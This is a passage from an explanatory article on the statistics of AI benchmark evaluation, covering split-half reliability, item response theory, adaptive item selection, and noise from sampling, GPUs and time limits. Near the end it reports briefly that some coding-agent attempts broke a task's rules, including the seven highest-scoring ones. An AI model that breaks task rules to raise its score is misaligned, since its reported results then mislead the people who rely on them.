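| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.981 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.985 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.994 | 1.00 |

These figures are about as favourable as they could be. The pool had more than 3,000 models, some of them barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues had also removed items that more than 95% of the models passed and items that correlated only weakly with the total score. Removing the weakly correlated items tends to raise the agreement between halves. Even so, with a rank correlation of 0.985 in a list of 3,000 models, a model's rank typically differs by about 150 places between the two halves.

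Alpha is easier to find in research that gives models questionnaires about personality or values. *Value Portrait* (2025), which tests the values models express, reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas from 0.93 to 0.97 for a questionnaire on which models describe themselves. Those descriptions did not match the models' behaviour, so the high alphas show only that the models described themselves consistently.

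### What a high coefficient can miss

Anything that affects both halves in the same way, such as a prompt format used throughout, counts as part of the stable score. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, found that alphas above 0.8 are common when models take multiple-choice personality tests, but that scores from differently worded versions of the same test agree poorly. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that models can also produce an artificially high alpha by agreeing with almost any flattering statement.

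Duplicated items raise the coefficient without adding any information. Copying each of the four items in the small example raises KR-20 from 0.80 to 0.91. This happens because a random split often puts an item in one half and its copy in the other, where they are certain to agree. Questions about the same passage or variants of the same template have a similar but weaker effect. Keeping each group of related items in the same half fixes the problem for split-half reliability. This doesn't work for alpha, because it averages over all the splits, including those that separate related items.

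Related models cause a different problem. Suppose a pool contains twenty fine-tuned versions of each of five base models, and the base models differ widely in ability. The coefficient will be high because the benchmark separates the five families, even if it can't separate the versions within a family. The hundred models also provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated models would. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) counts its eight models as only about five independent lines of training. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. When the analysis compared the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, the ceiling on reliability fell from 0.60 to 0.40 for MT-Bench and from 0.71 to 0.57 for AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of open-ended requests.

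Errors in the answer key can leave the coefficient unchanged. Suppose the key is wrong on 25 of the 500 items, and every model answers those items correctly. Every score is then 5 percentage points too low, but the coefficient is the same as it would be with a correct key. If the key's errors match mistakes that one company's models usually make, those models gain points in both halves, and the coefficient may even rise.

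Grading errors can also be hard to see in a reliability coefficient. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from error-free verdicts on the same answers. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. But the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which made its verdicts more consistent with each other and offset the loss.

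### Splitting repeated runs instead of questions

Researchers also apply these formulas to repeated runs, and the result then means something else. *Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.98 for its judge, but the five "items" in the formula were five runs of the judge on the same data. The figure shows that the judge gives nearly the same grades each time. It contains no information about whether other questions would rank the models differently. (Halves of the items have a further use, in checking how far a leaderboard's winner falls on tasks that played no part in choosing it, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does.)

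Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, split runs to check whether a surprising result was only noise. They put about 21,000 characters of nonsense words before benchmark questions and asked eight models each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but some questions became much harder for a model and others much easier. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00.

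Noisy measurements could produce this result even if the models shared the same weak spots. So Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs randomly in half, calculated the change on every question separately for each half, and correlated the two sets of changes. Across 200 random splits, the average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on the science benchmark GPQA, 0.60 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula would raise 0.73 to 0.84 and 0.50 to 0.67.

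Under Spearman's correction for measurement error, the remaining noise multiplies the correlation between two sets of changes by $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are their reliabilities. On MMLU-Pro that factor was at least 0.75 for every pair of models, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as 0.22 or more. Noise therefore can't explain the observed correlation of zero, and the models differ in which questions the extra text affects.

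The 0.73 and 0.50 measure how repeatable one model's pattern of changes is across a fixed set of questions. They are not the reliability of a ranking of models on MMLU-Pro or Humanity's Last Exam. Both kinds of figure depend on spread, but here the spread is between questions rather than between models. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on a SimpleQA question changed by an average of 9.6 points, and its halves correlated at 0.90. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the average change was 1.2 points and the correlation was 0.22. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models initially answered only 4% to 13% of questions correctly, so few questions had room to get worse. This probably explains part of the lower figure there.

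## Item response theory: how precisely a benchmark measures at each level of ability

A reliability coefficient summarizes a benchmark's precision in one number for a whole pool of models, but precision varies with ability. Two models that pass nearly every item can differ on only a few items, even if the benchmark separates weaker models well. Item response theory (IRT) estimates precision at each level of ability. It describes each model by an ability and each item by a few properties, and estimates both from the response matrix.

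### The curve for one item

Plotting the chance of passing an item against ability usually gives an S-shaped curve. Weak models almost always fail, strong models almost always pass, and the chance rises in between. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, describes the curve with

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

$\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. When $\theta = b$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half, so difficulty is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, models of ability −1, 0 and 1 pass 18%, 50% and 82% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, they would pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time. "Ability" means only the tendency to pass items like these under the same test conditions.

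The one-parameter form (1PL, or the Rasch model) gives every item the same discrimination. The three- and four-parameter forms add a floor $c$ and then a ceiling $d$:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The floor allows for guessing, which gives even a very weak model a 25% chance on a question with four options. A ceiling below 1 suits an item that the best models sometimes fail, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous.

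Forms with more parameters need more data than most model pools provide. Rivera and colleagues compared all four forms on their eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold between items on the same benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight, although it still scored better on seven under one criterion that penalizes extra parameters heavily. The floor was worth adding on only one benchmark, and the ceiling on none. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter form fitted worse than the three-parameter form. Since the three-parameter form is a special case of the four-parameter form, the best four-parameter fit can't be worse, so the fitting procedure must have failed to find it. The procedure was estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from the answers of about 170 models.

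### Fitting abilities and items together

A model's ability can be estimated by finding the $\theta$ that makes its answers most probable, but this requires knowing the item parameters. Estimating the item parameters in the same way requires knowing the abilities, and at the start neither is known. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, start from rough values, find the best abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then find the best item parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeat until the values settle. Rivera and colleagues instead assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, estimate the item parameters by averaging over that distribution, and then estimate each model's ability.

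With either method, the analyst also has to fix the scale. The formula depends only on $a(\theta - b)$, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. A common convention is to give the abilities in the pool a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that an ability of 3 is three standard deviations above the pool's average. Values from two studies aren't comparable unless the studies share some models or items that can link the scales.

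Under the 2PL, the most probable ability is the one that satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j x_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta)$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the model passed item $j$ and 0 if it failed. Among models that answered the same items, ability therefore depends only on the total discrimination of the items each model passed. Suppose the 40 items that only A passed have an average discrimination of 0.6, and the 30 that only B passed have an average of 1.2. The totals are 24 and 36, so B has the higher estimated ability even though A has the higher score. Passing a hard item counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty affects the comparison only when the models answered different items.

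This reweighting can systematically favour some families of models. Takayama and Shimizu plotted each model's ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answer, using questions on government and politics from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The points fell into several curved bands, so models with the same average could have quite different abilities. Most models in the upper band were derived from Mistral's.

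### Information and the standard error of an ability

An item is useful for estimating ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of passing. The slope of the 2PL curve measures this, and works out as $aP(1-P)$. The result of a single attempt also varies by chance, with variance $P(1-P)$. An item's Fisher information is the squared slope divided by that variance:

$$I_j(\theta) = \frac{[a_jP_j(1-P_j)]^2}{P_j(1-P_j)} = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

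An item provides the most information, $a^2/4$, about a model that has an even chance of passing it, and almost none about a model that is almost certain to pass or fail. Guessing reduces this information. If a model has a 25% chance of passing by guessing, the item provides 40% less information about a model whose ability matches its difficulty.

If a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is taken into account, the information from the items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then

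$$SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Take a benchmark of 100 items, all with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0:

| Ability | Expected score | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95% | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 99% | 2.4 | 0.64 |

The error in ability is almost five times as large at 3 as at 0, even though the formula for the standard error of a score gives 5.0 percentage points at ability 0 and only 1.0 at ability 3. This is because the expected score rises by 37.5 points per unit of ability near 0 and by only 1.6 near 3. Dividing each score's standard error by the corresponding slope gives the 0.13 and 0.64 in the table.

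### Reliable overall, but not among the strongest models

This benchmark would have a high reliability coefficient in a broad pool of models. If abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average error variance is about 0.036, which gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.036), or about 0.965. The large errors at the top of the ability range hardly affect this figure, because only about one model in 740 has an ability above 3.

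Now suppose that someone uses it to rank ten leading models whose abilities are centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Taking 0.64 as the error for all of them, the reliability is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.64^2} = 0.18$$

Two of these models would have to differ by about 1.8 units of ability, six times the group's standard deviation, for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

Adding harder items would improve precision at high ability with far fewer items than adding more of the same kind. Five items of difficulty 3, with the same discrimination, would provide more information about a model of ability 3 than the original 100 do. With items of the original kind, it would take about 2,300 to match at ability 3 the precision that 100 give at ability 0.

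Even the 0.64 is only a rough guide, because a model of ability 3 would pass all 100 items about a third of the time. No finite ability fits a perfect score best, since a higher $\theta$ always fits it better. Analysts usually handle this with a prior, an assumption about the distribution of abilities that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. With a standard normal prior, every model with a perfect score on this benchmark gets an estimated ability of 2.67, whether its true ability is 3 or 6.

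### Where real benchmarks are precise

Even very hard benchmarks can measure the strongest models less precisely than the others. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Total information peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to most of the models, and dropped substantially above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. But the engineering questions had 69% of their information above 0, compared with about 41% for mathematics and for the humanities and social sciences.

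Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, found a larger mismatch between item difficulty and model ability across 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. They used a neural network to fit the four-parameter form to the answers of 12 models. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, but the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether choosing informative items would help rank the strong models. They used rankings from two public sites where people vote on models' answers as the reference. Kendall's rank correlation with the reference was 0.24 using every item, 0.24 using 1,000 random items, and 0.90 using the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information. When they instead chose the 400 or 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models all scored the same, because those items separated only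 weak models from strong ones.

The improvement from 0.24 to 0.90 is less conclusive than it looks. Both coefficients could come from ranking just seven models, in which case the number of correctly ordered pairs rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. The item parameters also came from a pool that included the models being ranked. And people's votes reflect more than a model's ability to answer benchmark questions correctly.

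Some items provide no information at any level of ability. Takayama and Shimizu combined results for 6,544 model entries on MMLU and estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions, compared with 5 of the 193 on government and politics. The mathematics questions were hard for these models, and the estimates might be higher with stronger models.

Items of similar difficulty concentrate a benchmark's precision in a narrow range of ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that item difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 0.29 on HellaSwag. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. On ten of the benchmarks, the difficulties would have to shift by an average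 of at least 10% of that range to be evenly spread. An even spread is a default for evaluators with no reason to care more about one range of difficulty than another.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a benchmark can miss an improvement confined to a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, however many times the evaluator runs it. The logistic models in this section don't allow for such an improvement, because higher ability raises the chance of passing every item. The result therefore matters only if training can improve an AI model at some levels of difficulty and not others.

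### Choosing items for each model

If the most informative items are the ones a model has an even chance of passing, weak and strong models should get different items. Computerized adaptive tests for people already work this way. The test starts from a provisional ability estimate, usually the pool's average, and gives the model the item with the most information at that level. It then updates the estimate and chooses the next item. With a standard normal prior, passing a first item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.49, and failing lowers it to −0.49. If the remaining items have similar discriminations, the next one will have a difficulty close to the new estimate.

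Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to models during training. They fitted the 2PL to 102 models on each of six benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved stages of training). Their measure of noise adds up all the rises and falls in a model's result between checkpoints and divides by the net change over the whole run. A steady rise scores about 1, and larger values mean a more jagged curve:

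| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 50 or more items, most of the improvement came from choosing items adaptively. Replacing percentages with ability estimates made less difference, and with 500 items it made the results slightly noisier. Ability estimates helped more when Hofmann and colleagues used models' results on one benchmark to predict their ranks on another that tests the same skill. With 100 random items, using ability estimates instead of percentages reduced the average error from 16.9 places to 10.6. Choosing the items adaptively reduced it further, to 8.7.

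Adaptive testing can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. In one run on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. (The method also seldom chooses items with wrong keys, because they tend to have low discrimination.)

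Adaptive testing's advantage shrinks when the goal is to estimate the full benchmark's percentage score. On three safety benchmarks, Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive items estimated that score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A random sample estimates the full score directly, whereas an adaptive test has to convert its ability estimate into a percentage.

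Adaptive choice also can't supply hard items that the benchmark lacks. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items failed by every model in the original pool effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the models in that pool will soon reach these items, and the fitted parameters don't show which of them are harder. The parameters therefore need regular updates using results from newer models. Comparing two models also becomes less efficient if they answer different items, because a paired comparison can use only the items they share.

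### How stable the fitted parameters are

All these standard errors treat the item parameters as known, but the parameters are estimated too, often from a small pool of models. Exams for people typically have thousands of candidates, while a set of benchmark results may cover only tens or hundreds of models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in item parameters falls with the square root of the number of models, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items. Adding items therefore does little to improve the parameter estimates for existing items. Running a model repeatedly reduces its run-to-run noise but doesn't add an independent model to the pool. Related models add less information than their number suggests, for the same reason that they make a reliability coefficient look better supported than it is.

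Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from a small pool of models. Suppose every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. In a small pool, this pattern can easily arise by chance, and a procedure that selects the most discriminating items will pick those items first.

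Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves and fitting the 2PL separately to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Regularizing the fit with priors that make extreme values less likely raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

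Information depends on the square of discrimination, so even items that keep 68% of their discrimination provide only about 46% of the expected information near their difficulties. The true standard error there is about 1.5 times the calculated one, and for items that keep only 28%, it is about 3.6 times as large. A fit to the whole pool should be more stable than a fit to half of it, but the calculated precision of a short test made from the "best" items is still likely to be too high.

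Zhou and colleagues also checked stability, but they removed items rather than models. They refitted their network to random subsets of the items, and the new parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. Every refit used answers from the same 12 models, so this check can't show whether 12 other models would have given similar parameters.

### Whether item parameters survive translation

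Translation provides another test because it changes the wording of the questions but keeps their meaning. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on MGSM in 11 languages and on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. They fitted a separate item response model for each language and correlated the item parameters between languages.

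Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, correlating at about 0.5 on average under both the 1PL and the 2PL. Discrimination hardly carried over, averaging about 0.10. Noisy estimates don't explain this. When Dhar and colleagues split the models in half, discrimination estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.61 on average within a single MGSM language. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full pool, so noise alone would have reduced a perfect correlation between languages only to about 0.76. Related models in both halves may have inflated the 0.61, but probably not by enough for noise to explain a correlation as low as 0.10. An item's discrimination therefore seems to depend heavily on its wording, or on how well the models know the language.

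Many individual items also changed in difficulty between languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the tested items on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, the figures were 63% on MGSM and 69% on Global MMLU.

Discrimination was a poor basis for shortening the benchmarks too. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the items with the most information at ability 0 and checked whether they ranked models left out of the fitting in the same order as the full set did. On Global MMLU, the typical rank correlation with the full set was 1.00 for items chosen with the 1PL, 0.83 with the 2PL and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. Random selection gave about 0.70. All the methods did well on MGSM, where random selection gave 0.96. When the chosen items were used in another language,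 selecting them by average pass rate worked as well as the 1PL.

Estimates of discrimination can depend as much on the fitting method as on the data. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the 2PL with two standard methods, the discriminations correlated at only 0.13, because one method pushed them towards zero. Difficulties under the 1PL correlated at 0.93 between the two methods. A published discrimination is therefore hard to interpret unless the model pool, the language and the fitting method are also described.

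### When one ability is not enough

The forms of IRT described so far give each model a single ability. Under the 2PL, a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every item, so the 2PL can't represent models with different strengths. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this may be acceptable for language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text, and this shared training may dominate their results across many benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they gave each model several abilities, but a single scale across all six benchmarks was also worse than a separate scale for each. Rivera and colleagues needed more than one ability to describe their safety benchmarks.

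Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found that models can have very different strengths within a single benchmark. They analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, one based on Phi-3 and one on DeepSeek-R1, passed 3,253 and 3,239 items, but on 2,158 items one passed and the other failed. A paired comparison gives the 14-item gap between their totals a standard error of about 46 items, so neither model is detectably better overall.

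Luo and colleagues described such patterns by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map. The closer a model is to an item, the better its chance of answering correctly, after accounting for the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Items with the same correct answer often clustered together. The clearest case was Web of Lies, a task in which models work out whether someone is telling the truth. One model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", and another did the reverse. Their scores on the task were 49% and 51%, so they would look nearly equal on a single ability scale.

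These patterns also make the standard error of ability too small. The formula adds up information assuming that results are independent once ability is taken into account. When a model passes every "Yes" item and fails every "No" item, one habit almost completely determines the 250 results, much as a model can pass or fail questions about the same passage together.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct, and ranked the models again without that contribution. The Phi model fell from 396th to 814th, while the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate test of 17 models, a similar adjustment to a ranking based on option labels, such as A or B, reduced its correlation with a ranking based on the text of the options, from 0.98 to 0.88.

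## Running the same test again: seeds, sampling and hardware

The methods so far treat the response matrix as fixed. But if A and B answered the same 500 items again, some passes would become failures and vice versa, and the disagreements might split 33 to 36 instead of 40 to 30. An evaluator can measure this variation, called run noise, by repeating the test and reduce it by averaging the repeats.

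### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

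Temperature 0 should produce the same answer every time, but usually it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

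Results can differ between runs because of rounding combined with the load on the server. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. When other users send more requests, the batch grows, the order of additions changes, and the computed probabilities shift very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one is more probable, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different token.

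Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar fix for SGLang, a program for serving models. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

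Other differences between runs can look like hardware noise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three types of GPU, the chips that run the models. Up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs only because the runs were spread over two calendar days.

A fixed seed or deterministic software makes a result reproducible, but it is still only one of many possible results. If A was lucky with that seed, it will be equally lucky on every rerun, and the gap between A and B will still include that luck. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that the coding model DeepSWE, using the same scaffold, solved 31.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. The spread between runs was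 no smaller at temperature 0.

Small differences matter more for agents, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, tried to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, but then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched the single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

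### Splitting the error into question noise and run noise

Write $p_i$ for the chance that a model passes item $i$ on any one run. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{runs}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. Suppose a model scores 50%. If it always passes half the items and always fails the rest, all of the variance (0.25) comes from the items, and every run gives the same score. If it has an even chance on every item, all of the variance comes from the runs, and replacing the items with others of the same kind wouldn't change its expected score. We can't tell these two cases apart with only one run per item.

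The same split applies to the gap between two models. Averaging $K$ runs per item divides the run part by $K$ and leaves the question part alone:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}\right)}$$

For A and B, the variance of the item-by-item differences was 0.14. Suppose that repeated runs show 0.04 of this to be question variance and 0.10 run variance, half of it from each model. The table gives the standard error of the gap and the minimum detectable gap, in percentage points. The last two columns apply if only these 500 items matter, so that question noise drops out:

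| Runs per item | Standard error, new items | Detectable gap, new items | Standard error, same items | Detectable gap, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Running each item five times reduces the standard error from 1.7 to 1.1 points, but more runs can't reduce it below 0.9. If the measured gap stayed at exactly 2 points, it would become statistically significant at nine runs per item. But an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap would also need more items.

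Estimating the two parts from a few runs requires a correction. With five runs, each question's average still contains a fifth of the run variance, so the differences between A's and B's averages would have a variance of 0.06. Using that as the question variance would overstate it by half. Subtracting $\sigma_R^2/K$ corrects this. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate of question variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

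### What pairing and averaging achieve together

Pairing cancels much of the question noise but none of the run noise, because the two models' lucky and unlucky draws are independent. Averaging has the opposite strength, and Wang shows how much the two achieve together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. These figures are for models that pass about half the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
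|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging alone leaves the large spread in difficulty between problems, and pairing alone leaves the run noise. With both, what remains is the variation in how much better one model is from problem to problem. (The last column gives thresholds for significance. The minimum detectable gaps are about 1.4 times as large.)

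Wang analysed pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that run noise usually exceeded question noise in paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, where the models gave about 1,000 answers to each question, the run part of the standard error was around twice the question part. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was the larger of the two at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was the larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures. An evaluator therefore can't expect a lower temperature to make a comparison with one run per item more precise.

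Repeating the test helps much less with a single model's score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Twelve of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard remained statistically indistinguishable.

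This is compatible with Wang's results, because a single score contains all the variation in question difficulty that pairing would cancel. In the running example, A's variance is 0.16, of which 0.11 comes from questions and 0.05 from runs. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for A's score by 17%, but the interval for the gap between A and B by 47%.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the best number of runs for someone who is still building a benchmark:

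$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_Q^2}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If writing and checking an item costs ten times as much as running both models on it once, the formula gives five runs per item for comparing A with B. If new items cost nothing, it is best to run each model once on as many items as possible.

The average over runs is also not always the relevant measure, because it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, and some users will take the best of several attempts or a majority vote. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the first would solve everything and the second would still solve half. These measures can also differ widely for real agents.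 DeepSWE, with a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

### How much scores vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap would grow with more repetitions, so the standard deviation is more useful. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two full runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time.

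The number of runs per agent needed to detect a gap of $\delta$ follows from the standard deviation $s$ of an agent's score between runs:

$$K = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

At the median $s$ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36. These numbers apply only to performance on the same 500 tasks, because Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation leaves out question noise. For A and B, $s$ is 1.0 points, so four runs of each would be enough to detect a 2-point gap on those items.

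Scores vary less between runs on many other tests. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that when developers ran their Arabic-centred model three times on each benchmark, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks, including one with 100 questions on which the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. A total score can also stay stable while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models use particle-physics software, ten models' overall scores had an average standard deviation of only 1.3 points over five runs, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail. Safety results can also change between runs, with a model refusing a request in one run and complying in the next.

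At the other extreme, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated one configuration 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with 95 tasks, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this spread came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. On another tool-use benchmark, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found that rerunning the judge alone moved scores by nearly as much as rerunning the agent. The standard deviation across the 23 LiveMCPBench runs was 5.4 points. If every task were an independent draw with the same 69% chance of success, it would be 4.7 points, and differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller still. So something, such as a temporarily unavailable tool, probably affected many tasks in the same run. Adding tasks does little to reduce that kind of noise.

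When the test is a single task, run noise can easily exceed the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical variation between runs of one combination was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Run noise is less of a problem for a team that only needs a good program, because keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the result. But the team first has to discard attempts that break the task's rules, which included the seven highest scores.

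### Time limits and machine resources

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory, processor time and a working network, so its score depends partly on the machine. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

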